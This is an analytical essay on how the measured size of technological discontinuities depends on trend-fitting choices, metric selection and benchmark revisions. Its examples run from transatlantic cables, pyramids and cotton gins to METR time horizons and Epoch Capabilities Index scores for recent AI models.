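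A version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its stated aim is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than to make a rigorous forecast.

The most direct reply is Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). The essay agrees that exponential growth must end, but argues that analysts tend to expect the end too soon, as they did for years with solar power. When analysts don't understand what drives a trend, it recommends they assume the trend will last about as long again as it already has. For AI, that means roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. This estimate also depends on the choice of period, because it counts the trend from 2019, a start date the essay calls somewhat arbitrary.

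Later models provide a test of the single S-curve, which should be at half its ceiling at its inflection point in June 2025. METR's estimates on either side of that date were 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, so the ceiling should be between about three and four and a half hours. METR (2026) then put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. That is slightly too high for the curve, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) later corrected a fitting mistake that had raised its estimates for strong models.

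Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is much harder to reconcile with the S-curve. METR estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). METR had changed its set of tasks by then, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Raising the S-curve's ceiling in the same proportion would put it at only about seven hours.

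The failure of one S-curve does not show that growth is exponential. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's data, and all four matched it equally well. On the exponential, AI systems reach a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average. One of the accelerating curves gets there in November 2027, and the curve that levels off almost never does. A METR researcher replied that the other curves would probably fit poorly if Moss included models going back to 2019. When Moss added the older data, the curves still fitted about equally well, although the older models put a visible kink in the trend.

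The size of Mythos Preview's jump depends on these choices. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, a trend that doubles every seven months would have reached 16 hours about seven months after Mythos Preview did. Moss's exponential, which doubles every 4.3 months, would have reached it only about one month after. The S-curve would never have reached 16 hours, so the jump measured against it is infinite, as is any jump above a curve's ceiling. A hyperbola limits the size of any jump because it rises to infinity by a finite date.

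Steady exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete may not mean steady progress in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

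The model with two S-curves has not had a decisive test. Its projection stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026, but METR's chart ends in May, with Mythos Preview ahead of both projections. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to tell whether progress was levelling off.

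## How earlier progress makes a jump measure smaller

The measured size of a jump depends on the progress just before it, even when everyone agrees about the shape of the trend. An advance counts as fewer years of progress if it follows a period of fast progress, or if an earlier advance had already made part of the gain. An invented metric helps to separate the four effects involved.

The metric is at 400 units in year 0, 600 in year 100 and 800 in year 110. It grew by 2 units a year for the first 100 years, so the last 200 units equal 100 years of progress at that rate. They took 10 years, so the jump is 90 years.

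A faster previous rate makes the jump measure smaller because the calculation divides by that rate. If the metric had started at 200 units instead of 400, it would have been growing by 4 units a year, and the same jump from 600 to 800 would measure 40 years.

An earlier partial advance raises the level from which the next one starts. If the starting value is again 400 and a record of 700 is added in year 105, the final advance covers only 100 units. That would take 50 years at 2 units a year but took 5, so the advance measures 45 years. The step from 600 to 700 accounts for the other 45. As long as the rate stays at 2 units a year, splitting the jump only divides its 90 years between the two steps.

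In practice the rate changes because AI Impacts recalculates the average at each new record. By year 105 the metric has gained 300 units, or 2.86 a year, so the final advance measures 30 years. The two steps now add up to 75 years, 15 fewer than the single jump, although the metric reached the same value in the same year in both cases.

Restarting the trend reduces the measured size of the final advance further, to zero. The metric rose from 600 to 700 in five years, or 20 units a year. A researcher who takes this rate as the new trend will expect the metric to reach 800 in year 110, which is when it does.

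Newly found records can also make a jump measure smaller long after it happened. Suppose nobody knew about the record of 700 until a historian found it in an old trade journal. The discovery would split one jump of 90 years into two, of 45 and 30 years. Enough additional records could leave no jump at all. If the metric climbed from 600 to 800 in ten yearly steps of 20 units, the first step would measure 9 years and the last less than 5, so none would reach the ten-year threshold, even though the metric gained as much in those ten years as in the century before.

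### When a new trend starts

AI Impacts needed a rule for when to update the average and when to restart the trend, because the two give very different results. After one jump, its researchers keep the old trend and include the jump in its average. They generally start a new trend at the third point, after two jumps in a row.

Under this rule, the invented metric's steps to 700 and 800 measure 45 and 30 years. A further step to 900 in year 115 would measure zero years, because it falls on the new trend of 20 units a year. If the researchers had kept the old trend, with its average updated to 3.64 units a year, that step would measure about 22 years.

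A single jump is poor evidence of a lasting change of pace, which is the reason for waiting before restarting the trend. A trend restarted from the George Washington Bridge alone would have grown by about 250 metres a year. By 1935 it would have passed 1,991 metres, which was the actual record in 1998.

Waiting also has a drawback, because when progress speeds up for good, the rule can record two jumps before it starts a new trend. The case studies do not all apply the rule in the same way. The one on cotton gins, for example, starts its new trend at the fourth point.

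### The transatlantic cables

Before 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took more than a week. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives discontinuities of 2,085 years for the 1858 telegraph cable and 1,335 years for the 1866 cable. The 1866 cable brought by far the larger gain in speed, even though its figure is smaller. On Grace's graph of the records up to 1866, the 1858 jump is almost invisible.

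The updated average can explain this. Apart from Columbus's voyages, the data begin in 1841. If the previous rate is a straight-line average from that year, the 1858 cable added about 2,100 years of progress at the ships' pace to a period of only 17 years, which made the average about 124 times as fast. At the ships' pace, the 1866 gain would equal about 166,000 years, or about 80 times the 1858 gain, which fits the graph. If the 1858 cable had never worked, the 1866 jump would have measured about 168,000 years.

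The 1858 cable had this effect despite being barely usable. It failed after six weeks, and a 98-word message from Queen Victoria took more than 16 hours to send. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. From the autumn of 1858 until 1866, ships were again the fastest way to send a message of any length. But a record series keeps the best value ever reached, so the next cable's jump is still measured from the level the failed cable set.

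### Pyramids and towers

The Egyptian pyramids are a milder case. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*, the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC and 62.5 metres tall, was a jump of about 9,000 years. The Meidum Pyramid reached 91.65 metres about 40 years later and was a jump of about 1,000 years.

Djoser's measured jump is nine times as large as Meidum's, mostly because its step was larger. Djoser was nearly five times as tall as the previous record of 13 metres, while Meidum was 47% taller than Djoser. On the exponential trend that AI Impacts used for this period, Djoser's step was about four times as large as Meidum's. The remaining factor of a little more than two comes from the previous growth rate, which Djoser had raised by the time Meidum was built.

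Grace does not count Meidum as a robust discontinuity, because it is unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser. The next record holder, the Bent Pyramid, appears as a jump of only 12 years, as expected if the trend had restarted after two jumps. AI Impacts ignored this jump because the pyramid's construction date is too uncertain for so small a figure.

The pyramids also show the danger of restarting a trend. Five successive pyramids raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century. At that pace, the record would have passed 300 metres within another two hundred years. Instead, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, and the record did not reach 300 metres until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

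The size of the Eiffel Tower's jump depends heavily on which earlier buildings are in the series. It was a jump of about 10,000 years measured against the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years measured against the tallest structures standing at the time. Because some medieval spires had been lost, the second series includes several churches shorter than Lincoln Cathedral had been in 1311. One was St Nikolai in Hamburg, at 147.3 metres in 1874. The record then rose by 2.2 metres a year to the Washington Monument's 169.3 metres in 1884, and this rate gives the figure of 54 years. The tower's jump is therefore almost 200 times smaller in the second series because of earlier growth that mostly regained lost height.

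### The cotton gins before Whitney's

Two obscure cotton gins, the foot gin and Joseph Eve's gin, were far larger jumps, measured in years, than Eli Whitney's. Workers drove the foot gin, first recorded in 1747, with their feet, which left both hands free to feed in cotton. Eve's gin of 1788 fed itself and ran on animal, wind or water power. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* rates each as a jump of more than 1,000 years in cotton ginned per person per day, compared with 23 years for an improved version of Whitney's gin from about 1795.

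Whitney's figure is small mainly because the gain is divided by a fast earlier rate of progress. In the project's data, productivity grew by about 0.05% a year before the foot gin and by about 4% a year from then on. The improved Whitney gin was roughly three times as productive as Eve's. At the 0.05% rate, that gain would have equalled around 2,400 years of progress.

This case also contains a real example of a missing record. All the credible productivity figures are for later variants of Whitney's machine, which were better than his original of 1793. If the original accounted for half of the progress since Eve's gin, the single jump of 23 years would become a jump of 13 years for the original, followed by an improvement too small to reach the ten-year threshold.

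Missing records could explain the two earlier jumps as well, since the sources are mostly second-hand or third-hand. The conference abstract *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South* says that very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, so undiscovered records are quite plausible.

Even if the figures for Eve's gin are right, few growers benefited from it, because it was expensive and notoriously unreliable. Most kept using the foot gin, so for them Whitney's machine was a larger improvement than the record series shows. Like the 1858 cable, Eve's gin raised the starting level for the next jump more than it helped most people.

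The printing press is another famous invention that stands out less because of earlier progress. The real price of books seems to have dropped sharply after its invention. But Grace reports a similarly large drop shortly before, supposedly because paper had replaced parchment, so the later drop does not stand out in the short price history available.

The order of discovery can also affect the size of a jump. Physicists had found the first of the cuprates, a family of ceramic superconductors, only a year before another cuprate made the 140-year jump from 35 to 93 kelvin. Grace guesses that many less surprising cuprates were still undiscovered. If somebody had first found one that superconducted at up to 64 kelvin, there would have been two moderate jumps, of about 70 and 36 years, instead of one large one.

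### AI models in late 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a recent example with well-documented dates. In the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's table, the record rises from 126.2 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models then raised it to 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 and to 142.7 with o1 in December 2024.

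The two gains were similar, at 6.6 and 6.0 points. If the previous rate is the average since GPT-4, the September advance measures 2.0 years and the December one 0.6. Without the September models, and with no other record in between, the December advance would measure 3.7 years. The table lists these results next to those for the invented metric.

| How the last advance is measured | Invented metric (years) | o1, December 2024 (years) |
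|---|---|---|
| No record in between | 90 | 3.7 |
| Record in between, old rate kept | 45 | 1.7 |
| Record in between, average updated | 30 | 0.6 |
| Record in between, new pace taken as the trend | 0 | −0.05 |

The last figure is negative because o1 arrived about three weeks later than the pace from June to September would have predicted.

Without the September 2024 reasoning models, OpenAI's rivals would have filled part of the gap, because several models that Google and Anthropic released between September and December would have held the record. The best of them, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2 six days before o1 appeared. With these models in the series, o1's jump measures 1.4 years instead of 3.7. Frequent releases have kept the steps small since then. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024,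 with each lead typically lasting about seven weeks. If developers released half as many models, each release would tend to look like a bigger jump, even if research advanced at the same speed.

These sizes can change without any new model, because ECI scores are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI fits the other scores jointly to all its benchmark results, so adding a result for one model can slightly change another model's score. In a table from around July 2026, GPT-4 had 125.8 points. With that score, the September and December advances measure 1.8 and 0.6 years, and without the September advance, the December one measures about 3.3 years.

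The uncertainty is much larger than these revisions. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. At the lower end, the September advance measures only 0.7 years. At the upper end, GPT-4 would be slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there would be no earlier progress to divide by.

Starting the trend from GPT-4 also makes the later jumps look larger. GPT-4 was so far ahead that it led for about a year, so the trend rises by only 3 points a year. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021 and finds growth of about 8 points a year up to April 2024, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. At that rate, the September advance measures 0.6 years, and the December advance without September's measures about 1.1. A large advance therefore makes the next jump measure smaller if it falls inside the period used for the trend, and larger if the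 trend starts just after it.

### The objection from fast-moving fields

Some readers of Grace's results object that requiring a jump to equal a fixed number of years of progress nearly rules out discontinuities in fields that move quickly. The arithmetic supports this objection. When a metric grows by 0.05% a year, as cotton ginning apparently did before 1747, a century of progress is an improvement of about 5%. When a metric doubles every two years, ten years of progress is a 32-fold improvement, and a century of progress is about a million-billion-fold. In the second case, a sudden tenfold improvement would not count as even a moderate discontinuity.

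Grace lists nine events since 1900 that caused robust discontinuities, and seven of them happened by 1960. Faster progress may have made later advances less likely to qualify, although nine events are too few to rule out other explanations.

One proposed remedy is to measure time by the general pace of technology instead of in calendar years. If technology as a whole moved 25 times as fast as in a chosen baseline period, a four-year jump would count as 100 baseline years. Its proposer suspected that AlexNet, an image-recognition system that Grace found to be only a few years ahead of a very short trend, would then count as a discontinuity.

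Such a clock would not always make recent jumps larger, because it also lengthens the waiting time that the formula subtracts. Suppose that technology in general moved ten times as fast between years 100 and 110 of the invented series as it had before. Those ten years would count as 100, and the jump from 600 to 800 would shrink from 90 years to zero, because the metric would have moved only as fast as technology in general.

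Researchers would also have to choose what to base the clock on. Patent counts, economic growth and research spending would each give a different clock, and the choice would add another judgement to a method that already requires many.

The best reason to keep calendar years is that people prepare for technology in calendar time. If a law takes five years to pass, a capability that arrives four years early causes the same difficulty whether technology is moving quickly or slowly. The objection is much stronger against the thresholds of 10 and 100 years. Epoch AI reports a rise of 14 points a year on the ECI since September 2024. At that rate, a ten-year jump would take more than 140 points, but the record rose only 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A threshold that high would miss advances that come early enough to disrupt people's plans.

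### The objection from the archives

Another objection is that a researcher with enough hindsight and a free choice of variables can nearly always find some number that was rising slowly before a famous breakthrough, which makes the breakthrough look continuous. On this view, a rise that only a few specialists could have noticed is little evidence of how sudden the change was for everyone else. European shipbuilders, for example, saw ships grow gradually, but the Aztecs had seen none of the earlier ships when the large ones arrived.

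The cotton gin shows why the complaint is plausible. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book supplied much of the project's data, argues that continuity marked the history of the gin in America. AI Impacts notes that she may mean something different by "continuity".

But searching for more records can remove a large jump only if the right intermediate records existed. The first step away from the old trend is always measured at the old rate, so finding one record halfway up leaves a substantial jump below it. In the invented series, even a researcher who restarts the trend at year 105 still has a jump of 45 years from 600 to 700. For nuclear weapons, the missing records would have to begin with an explosive little more than 1% stronger than the best chemical one, since that is about ten years of progress at the old rate, and it is hard to see what such a weapon could have been.

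New records can also make a jump larger. If a historian discovered that the invented metric had already stood at 500 in year 0, the previous rate would fall to 1 unit a year and the jump would grow from 90 years to 190. Including the *Thalamegos* would have had a similar effect on Sempere's series of ships.

The complaint about viewpoint is harder to answer, because one number cannot describe how sudden a change was for both the shipbuilders and the Aztecs. The size in years describes the record series, so estimating how surprised a particular group was requires the simulated forecasts that Korzekwa separates from description.

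### Whether the smaller figure is an error

Much of the reduction in measured size is appropriate, because a forecaster should usually be less surprised by an advance that follows other fast progress. For o1, two forecast dates give different sizes, and both are correct. Someone extending the average in June 2024 would have expected o1's score 3.7 years later than it came, while someone doing the same in September, after seeing o1-mini, would have been off by only 0.6 years.

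By the same reasoning, a record discovered only a century later should not count, because it could not have made the jump less surprising to anyone at the time. It is less clear whether an unusable record should count. The 1858 cable barely improved communication, but it proved that a telegraph signal could cross the ocean, which anyone forecasting the next cable needed to know.

Even the reduced figure of 1,335 years arguably overstates how surprising the 1866 cable was to anyone following the project. Grace explains that most of the eight-year delay came from a lack of support for another attempt. In 1865, a ship laid more than a thousand miles of cable before the cable broke and its end was lost at sea.

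The updated average is the least defensible part of the calculation. In year 105 of the invented series, there is a case for expecting either the old pace of 2 units a year or the new pace of 20, but no particular reason to expect the average of 2.86. Using that average gives a jump of 30 years, compared with 45 years if the old pace is expected and zero if the new one is. A forecaster would also get 30 years by giving the new pace a one-in-three chance. For o1, the same method is equivalent to giving the new pace a chance of nearly two in three.

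That difference in confidence comes only from the length of the earlier series. A burst of progress barely changes an average taken over a century but largely determines one taken over 15 months. This is also why the 1858 cable could multiply the previous rate by more than a hundred, while Djoser, with thousands of years of records behind it, only about doubled it.

A researcher can limit the problem by reporting the whole run of advances as well as each step. The run from June to December 2024 was 3.7 years ahead of the average from before the run, while its last step was 0.6 years ahead of the average at that point. Readers who see only the second figure could easily conclude that little unusual had happened that year.

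## Choosing what to measure

The size of a jump also depends on which quantity a researcher follows, as the many possible metrics for the cotton gin illustrate.

### Nuclear weapons and penicillin

Nuclear weapons came about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend when measured by energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that fitting the earlier data with a straight line, or with an exponential that ignores early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years. If anything, these figures are slightly too low, because they use the weight of the whole bomb for nuclear weapons but only the weight of the explosive material for earlier explosives.

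Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, asked why we should measure explosives by energy per weight in particular. If the goal was to cause explosions cheaply, energy per dollar might be a better metric. Her group's rough estimates show no clear gain in energy per 2014 dollar from the first nuclear weapons.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
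| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development and factories | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons that the US planned in 2013 | $400 |

The figure of $16,800 comes from an anecdote in which the pilot about to drop the Nagasaki bomb put its cost at about $25 million. The figure of $111,000 comes from spreading the Manhattan Project's estimated $20 billion cost over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests. The prices of conventional explosives cover only the explosive itself, so finished conventional bombs may have cost far more.

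AI Impacts could not measure a discontinuity in cost without a longer series of prices. But the estimates show that cost did not improve nearly as much as power per weight, which rose more than 2,000-fold. If cost had improved as much, a ton of TNT equivalent would have cost less than $5.

AI Impacts suggests that progress may be smoothest on the metrics people care about most, because people search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. On this view, armies cared about explosive power per weight, but cared more about the cost of that power. Nuclear weapons fit this view, but they are only one case, and their costs are so uncertain that they are weak evidence for it.

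For penicillin, AI Impacts considered four metrics of success against syphilis in the United States. Reported cases fell by around 80% in fifteen years, but the largest single step, in 1944, equalled only four years of earlier progress. The data begin in 1941, so there is very little earlier trend to compare that step with. The largest step in deaths equalled five years of earlier progress, but it came around 1940, two years before the country had produced enough penicillin to treat ten patients. A national campaign against syphilis that began in 1938 may explain part of that fall.

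The third metric was the cure rate. The older treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it, compared with about 85% for penicillin in 1944. But the older treatment took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could finish the course.

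Penicillin therefore looks slightly worse if the metric counts cures among patients who finished treatment. Among all patients who started, the same figures suggest that the cure rate rose from about 23% to more than 80%. This comparison is rough because AI Impacts did not check that both figures used the same definition of a cure.

Penicillin may not stand out even on the fourth metric, the whole burden of treatment, because the arsenic drugs had already replaced mercury around 1910. Mercury treatment took years, killed many patients and was not obviously helpful.

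### Features, performance and value

AI Impacts classified its 38 metrics in two ways. One classification is by subject:

- Technical metrics describe basic physical quantities, such as the intensity of light.
- Product metrics describe usable goods and services, such as the size of the largest ship.
- Industry metrics describe a whole industry, such as the total production of books.
- Societal metrics describe society at large, such as deaths from syphilis.

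The other way to classify metrics is by how closely they match what people are trying to achieve. A feature, such as a ship's size, is a desirable characteristic but far from the whole purpose of the work. A performance proxy, such as cotton ginned per person per day, roughly measures that purpose. A value proxy, such as the cost-effectiveness of explosives, also takes account of costs.

AI Impacts found most of its discontinuities in product features. The table counts all jumps of at least ten years, whether robust or not.

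| Class of metric | Number of metrics | Metrics with a jump | Jumps per metric | Large jumps per metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other classes | 8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The 22 metrics that are not product features average 0.7 jumps each. The three value proxies had none at all.

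A plausible reason for this difference is that designers can often improve one feature greatly by sacrificing others, as Brunel did when he built the *Great Eastern* far too large for its owners to fill. The record for that feature then jumps, while a metric that includes the sacrifices shows a smaller gain or even a loss. If this explanation is right, jumps in product features are weak evidence of how abruptly a technology's overall value improves.

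How AI Impacts picked its metrics could also explain the difference. It looked for likely jumps and favoured metrics with easily available data. Grace points out that outsiders may be better at spotting jumps in some kinds of metric than in others, and that product features are relatively easy to measure. Value proxies are so hard to measure that the researchers could have missed jumps in them.

The researchers excluded metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons. AI Impacts gives the example of seltzer deliveries from one grocery shop to Grace's street, around the time her household discovered that the shop had the cheapest seltzer. Anyone can invent such a metric, so there is no natural way to count all the jumps in the world.

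According to AI Impacts' summaries, at least 61 of the 88 jumps also come from just four subjects: warships, tall structures, bridges and Atlantic crossings. Some events are counted in several series. Columbus's second voyage, for example, appears in the speed records for passengers, messages and military payloads. The two warship series contribute 17 jumps, all of which disappear if the trend is treated as a hyperbola. Without those two series, product features would still have about four jumps each, so warships alone do not explain the difference.

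Comparing several metrics for the same event would be a better test, because the choice of event could not favour one class of metric. There are too few such comparisons so far to settle the question. Nuclear weapons fit the expected pattern, with a huge jump in a feature and no clear jump in value. Whitney's cotton gin was probably a moderate jump in performance, but its effect on cost is unclear.

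Atlantic crossings offer some evidence on whether attention makes progress smoother. From 1841 to 1909, shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner in regular service. In that period, passenger speeds had one jump, equal to about ten years of progress at the previous rate. Between 1938 and 1974, when the record seems to have been less of a goal, aircraft made four jumps of 19 to 25 years each. AI Impacts considers this weak support for the idea that jumps are more common in metrics that receive less attention. But competition could produce this pattern without making the technology itself improve more smoothly, because frequent record attempts keep the steps between records small, as frequent releases do for AI models.

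### When a second requirement comes first

Some metrics count a technology only after it meets a separate requirement. The Atlantic speed record, for instance, excludes any vehicle that cannot cross the Atlantic. A new technology can overtake the old one before it meets the requirement, without affecting the record. When it qualifies, its accumulated lead appears in the record all at once.

Grace thinks this happened with the first non-stop transatlantic flight. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, in 1919, they were about four times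 as fast as the liners.

The wait for aeroplanes with enough range to cross made the jump larger, and rough arithmetic shows by how much. If aircraft speed rose steadily from the Wright Flyer's 26 knots to the 106 knots of the 1919 flight, it gained 5 knots a year. AI Impacts' figure of 351 years implies that ships had been gaining only about 0.22 knots a year. Each year of waiting therefore added about 22 years to the jump. If aeroplanes had been able to cross in 1911, at 66 knots, the jump would have been about 180 years.

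In 1919, aeroplanes caused a 351-year jump in the speed of ocean crossings but no jump in airspeed. The results differ because only the first metric required crossing an ocean. In the airspeed record from 1903 to 1976, AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of more than ten years, in 1956.

For intercontinental ballistic missiles, physics connects the requirement to the speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must be going fast enough at the start to travel the whole distance. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, has a range of:

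range = 2u² / g

Here u is the horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Because the range is proportional to the square of the speed, going nine times as far requires three times the speed.

The Soviet R-7 made the first successful test flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that it averaged about 10,000 knots, about 500 years ahead of the previous trend. Its exact speed is uncertain, but by the paper's calculation, the jump would be under 100 years only if the missile had been slower than 2,314 knots. At that speed, its calculated range would be less than 300 kilometres, too short to cross the ocean.

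Even at the Atlantic's narrowest point, a ballistic missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross, which would have been 300 to 400 years ahead of the trend in 1957. Any ballistic missile that crossed the Atlantic that year therefore had to be a large discontinuity.

The jump happened because rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes and could not qualify until they were far above the existing record. Physics did not make it inevitable regardless of timing. Grace notes that there would have been no discontinuity if aeroplanes had reached missile speeds first, or if rockets had improved only as fast as aeroplanes.

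Observers could have seen such a jump coming if they had followed the speed of rockets as well as the record for crossing the Atlantic. They could have used the formula to calculate the speed needed, and so roughly how large the jump would be, and estimated a date from the trend in rocket speeds. The R-7's designers knew that a jump was coming, since they originally planned for 13,000 knots. For the 1919 flight, the corresponding clues were the range and speed of aeroplanes.

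This kind of forecast requires knowing what is holding the new technology back, and the technology must already be improving. It would not have worked for nuclear weapons, because there were no weaker nuclear explosives whose progress anyone could have followed. Nuclear weapons do involve a threshold, since a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, but AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. A few years before the first bombs, even physicists did not generally think them possible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* argues that they seem to have been worth building before anyone discovered how, because the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised it could.

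### A change in what people wanted

A record can also jump because somebody wants something new, as the Paris Gun probably shows. Its shells reached 42,300 metres in 1918, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) measures as 227 years ahead of the previous trend. It also lists a balloon that reached 7,280 metres in 1803, so the gun raised the record at most about sixfold, and Grace's figure of around one mile for the previous record must be too low.

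The gun's designers sacrificed explosive payload and barrel life to achieve this. *Paris Gun begins bombardment of Paris* reports that each 120-kilogram shell carried only 7 kilograms of explosive and that the barrel needed replacing after 65 shots. The German army fired 351 shells at Paris between March and August 1918, delivering about two and a half tonnes of explosive. A metric based on destruction would probably show no advance.

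The German army wanted to frighten Parisians, and its shells climbed so high only because they had to travel a long way. Grace suggests that the altitude record may follow changing demand for things that happen to require height more than it follows technical progress. The next record fits this idea. The Treaty of Versailles banned guns of this type, so in the 1930s the German army became interested in rockets as a replacement. Its V-2 set the next altitude record in 1942, a jump equal to 120 years of progress at the previous rate.

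If gunmakers could have built a weapon like the Paris Gun years earlier, the greatest achievable height rose more smoothly than the record height. Record series contain only what people built, so to show that the gun reflected a change in demand, a historian would need evidence that earlier barrels and propellants were good enough to make one.

Missing records could also explain the gain. AI Impacts knows of only one earlier record-setting gun, from 1914, and may have missed others. It calculates that even if the gain were spread evenly over the four years between the two guns, each year would still contain more than fifty years of unexpected progress.

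### Narrow and broad metrics

A researcher also has to choose how broad a metric to use. The record for the tallest building, for example, is narrower than the record for the tallest structure, which also includes towers and masts. The table shows AI Impacts' results for the same structures in three records. "None" means no discontinuity of ten years or more.

| Structure | Tallest building (years) | Tallest freestanding structure (years) | Tallest structure (years) |
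|---|---|---|---|
| Singer Building, 1908 | Over 300 | None | None |
| Metropolitan Life Tower, 1909 | Over 300 | None | None |
| Empire State Building, 1931 | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| KVLY-TV mast, 1963 | None | None | 20 |
| Taipei 101, 2004 | 13 | None | None |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | 90 | About 30 | None |

The two early skyscrapers were large jumps in the height record for buildings but did not affect the broader records, because the Eiffel Tower was already much taller. The KVLY-TV mast in North Dakota, by contrast, counts only in the broadest record because cables hold it up.

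Grace expects narrow metrics to be jumpier than broad ones, because differences average out in broader ones. For instance, the top speed of Volkswagens should rise less smoothly than the top speed of all cars. But she notes that a broad record can change pace suddenly when one narrow trend overtakes another.

Both can be true, because there are different ways to combine trends. Suppose an old technology starts at 100 units and gains 1 unit a year, while a new one starts at zero and gains 6 units a year. Their average rises by a steady 3.5 units a year, which hides the difference between them. The record is the higher of the two at any time. It grows by 1 unit a year until year 20, when the new technology catches up at 120 units, and by 6 units a year after that. A graph of the record bends sharply in year 20 but doesn't jump.

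The corner can still produce a discontinuity if records are infrequent. If the next record after year 20 comes in year 23, it will be 138 units. The 18 extra units would have taken 18 years at the old rate, and subtracting the three years that passed gives a jump of 15 years. If a second requirement kept the new technology from qualifying until year 30, the new technology would enter at 180 units, one year after the old technology reached 129. The jump would then be 50 years, even though both technologies improved steadily throughout.

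Altitude records show that a narrower metric can also be smoother. After 1803, the record for any object has four jumps of at least ten years. AI Impacts (2022) found only one in the record for people, a jump of 23 years when Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. Requiring a passenger excludes the Paris Gun's shells and the early rockets. This requirement probably also contributed to Gagarin's jump, because a V-2 had reached 174,600 metres in 1944, long before rockets could carry people safely.

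A forecaster can use both broad and narrow metrics. A broad metric shows whether anything has overtaken the best existing technology, and narrow metrics can show which technology is about to do so.

### When the test itself changes

The tests that measure AI change often, whereas a metre was the same length in 1826 as in 1931. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence behind AI forecasts up to August 2026, using 62 selected AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. The audit treats a score as the result of the model together with the test version, the model's instructions and tools, the computing power it can use to answer, and the marking method. Changing any of these other factors can change the score without any improvement in the model.

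Changing the tasks used to measure progress can change how fast it appears to be, as with METR's measure of AI time horizons. Costa compared the results of seven systems on the old and new versions of METR's tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the new results rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones, so each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Models whose horizons doubled every seven months on the old version would appear to double every 5.8 months on the new version. A graph that switched versions halfway would show progress speeding up even if the pace of AI research had not changed.

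The revision could also create an apparent jump. It raised GPT-5's result from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. At one doubling every seven months, that increase equals about four and a half months of progress.

The new version's tasks may measure strong models better, in which case the old version understated progress and the new one does not exaggerate it. The mistake is to join scores from the two versions without converting them.

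Seven systems are too few to make that conversion precise. Costa's 95% confidence interval for the factor of 1.206 runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the true difference could be very small or almost twice as large as the estimate. Reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems.

The choice of scale adds to the uncertainty. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In percentage points, MMLU-Pro scores rose about 1.3 times as fast as MMLU scores. On a scale based on the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, the two rose at almost the same rate. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more reasoning, so the two exams may not measure quite the same ability.

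METR's revised time horizons supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so revisions by METR alone could change the apparent pace of progress across much of the record. Because Costa selected the systems, this share applies only to the audit, and other collections might be more varied.

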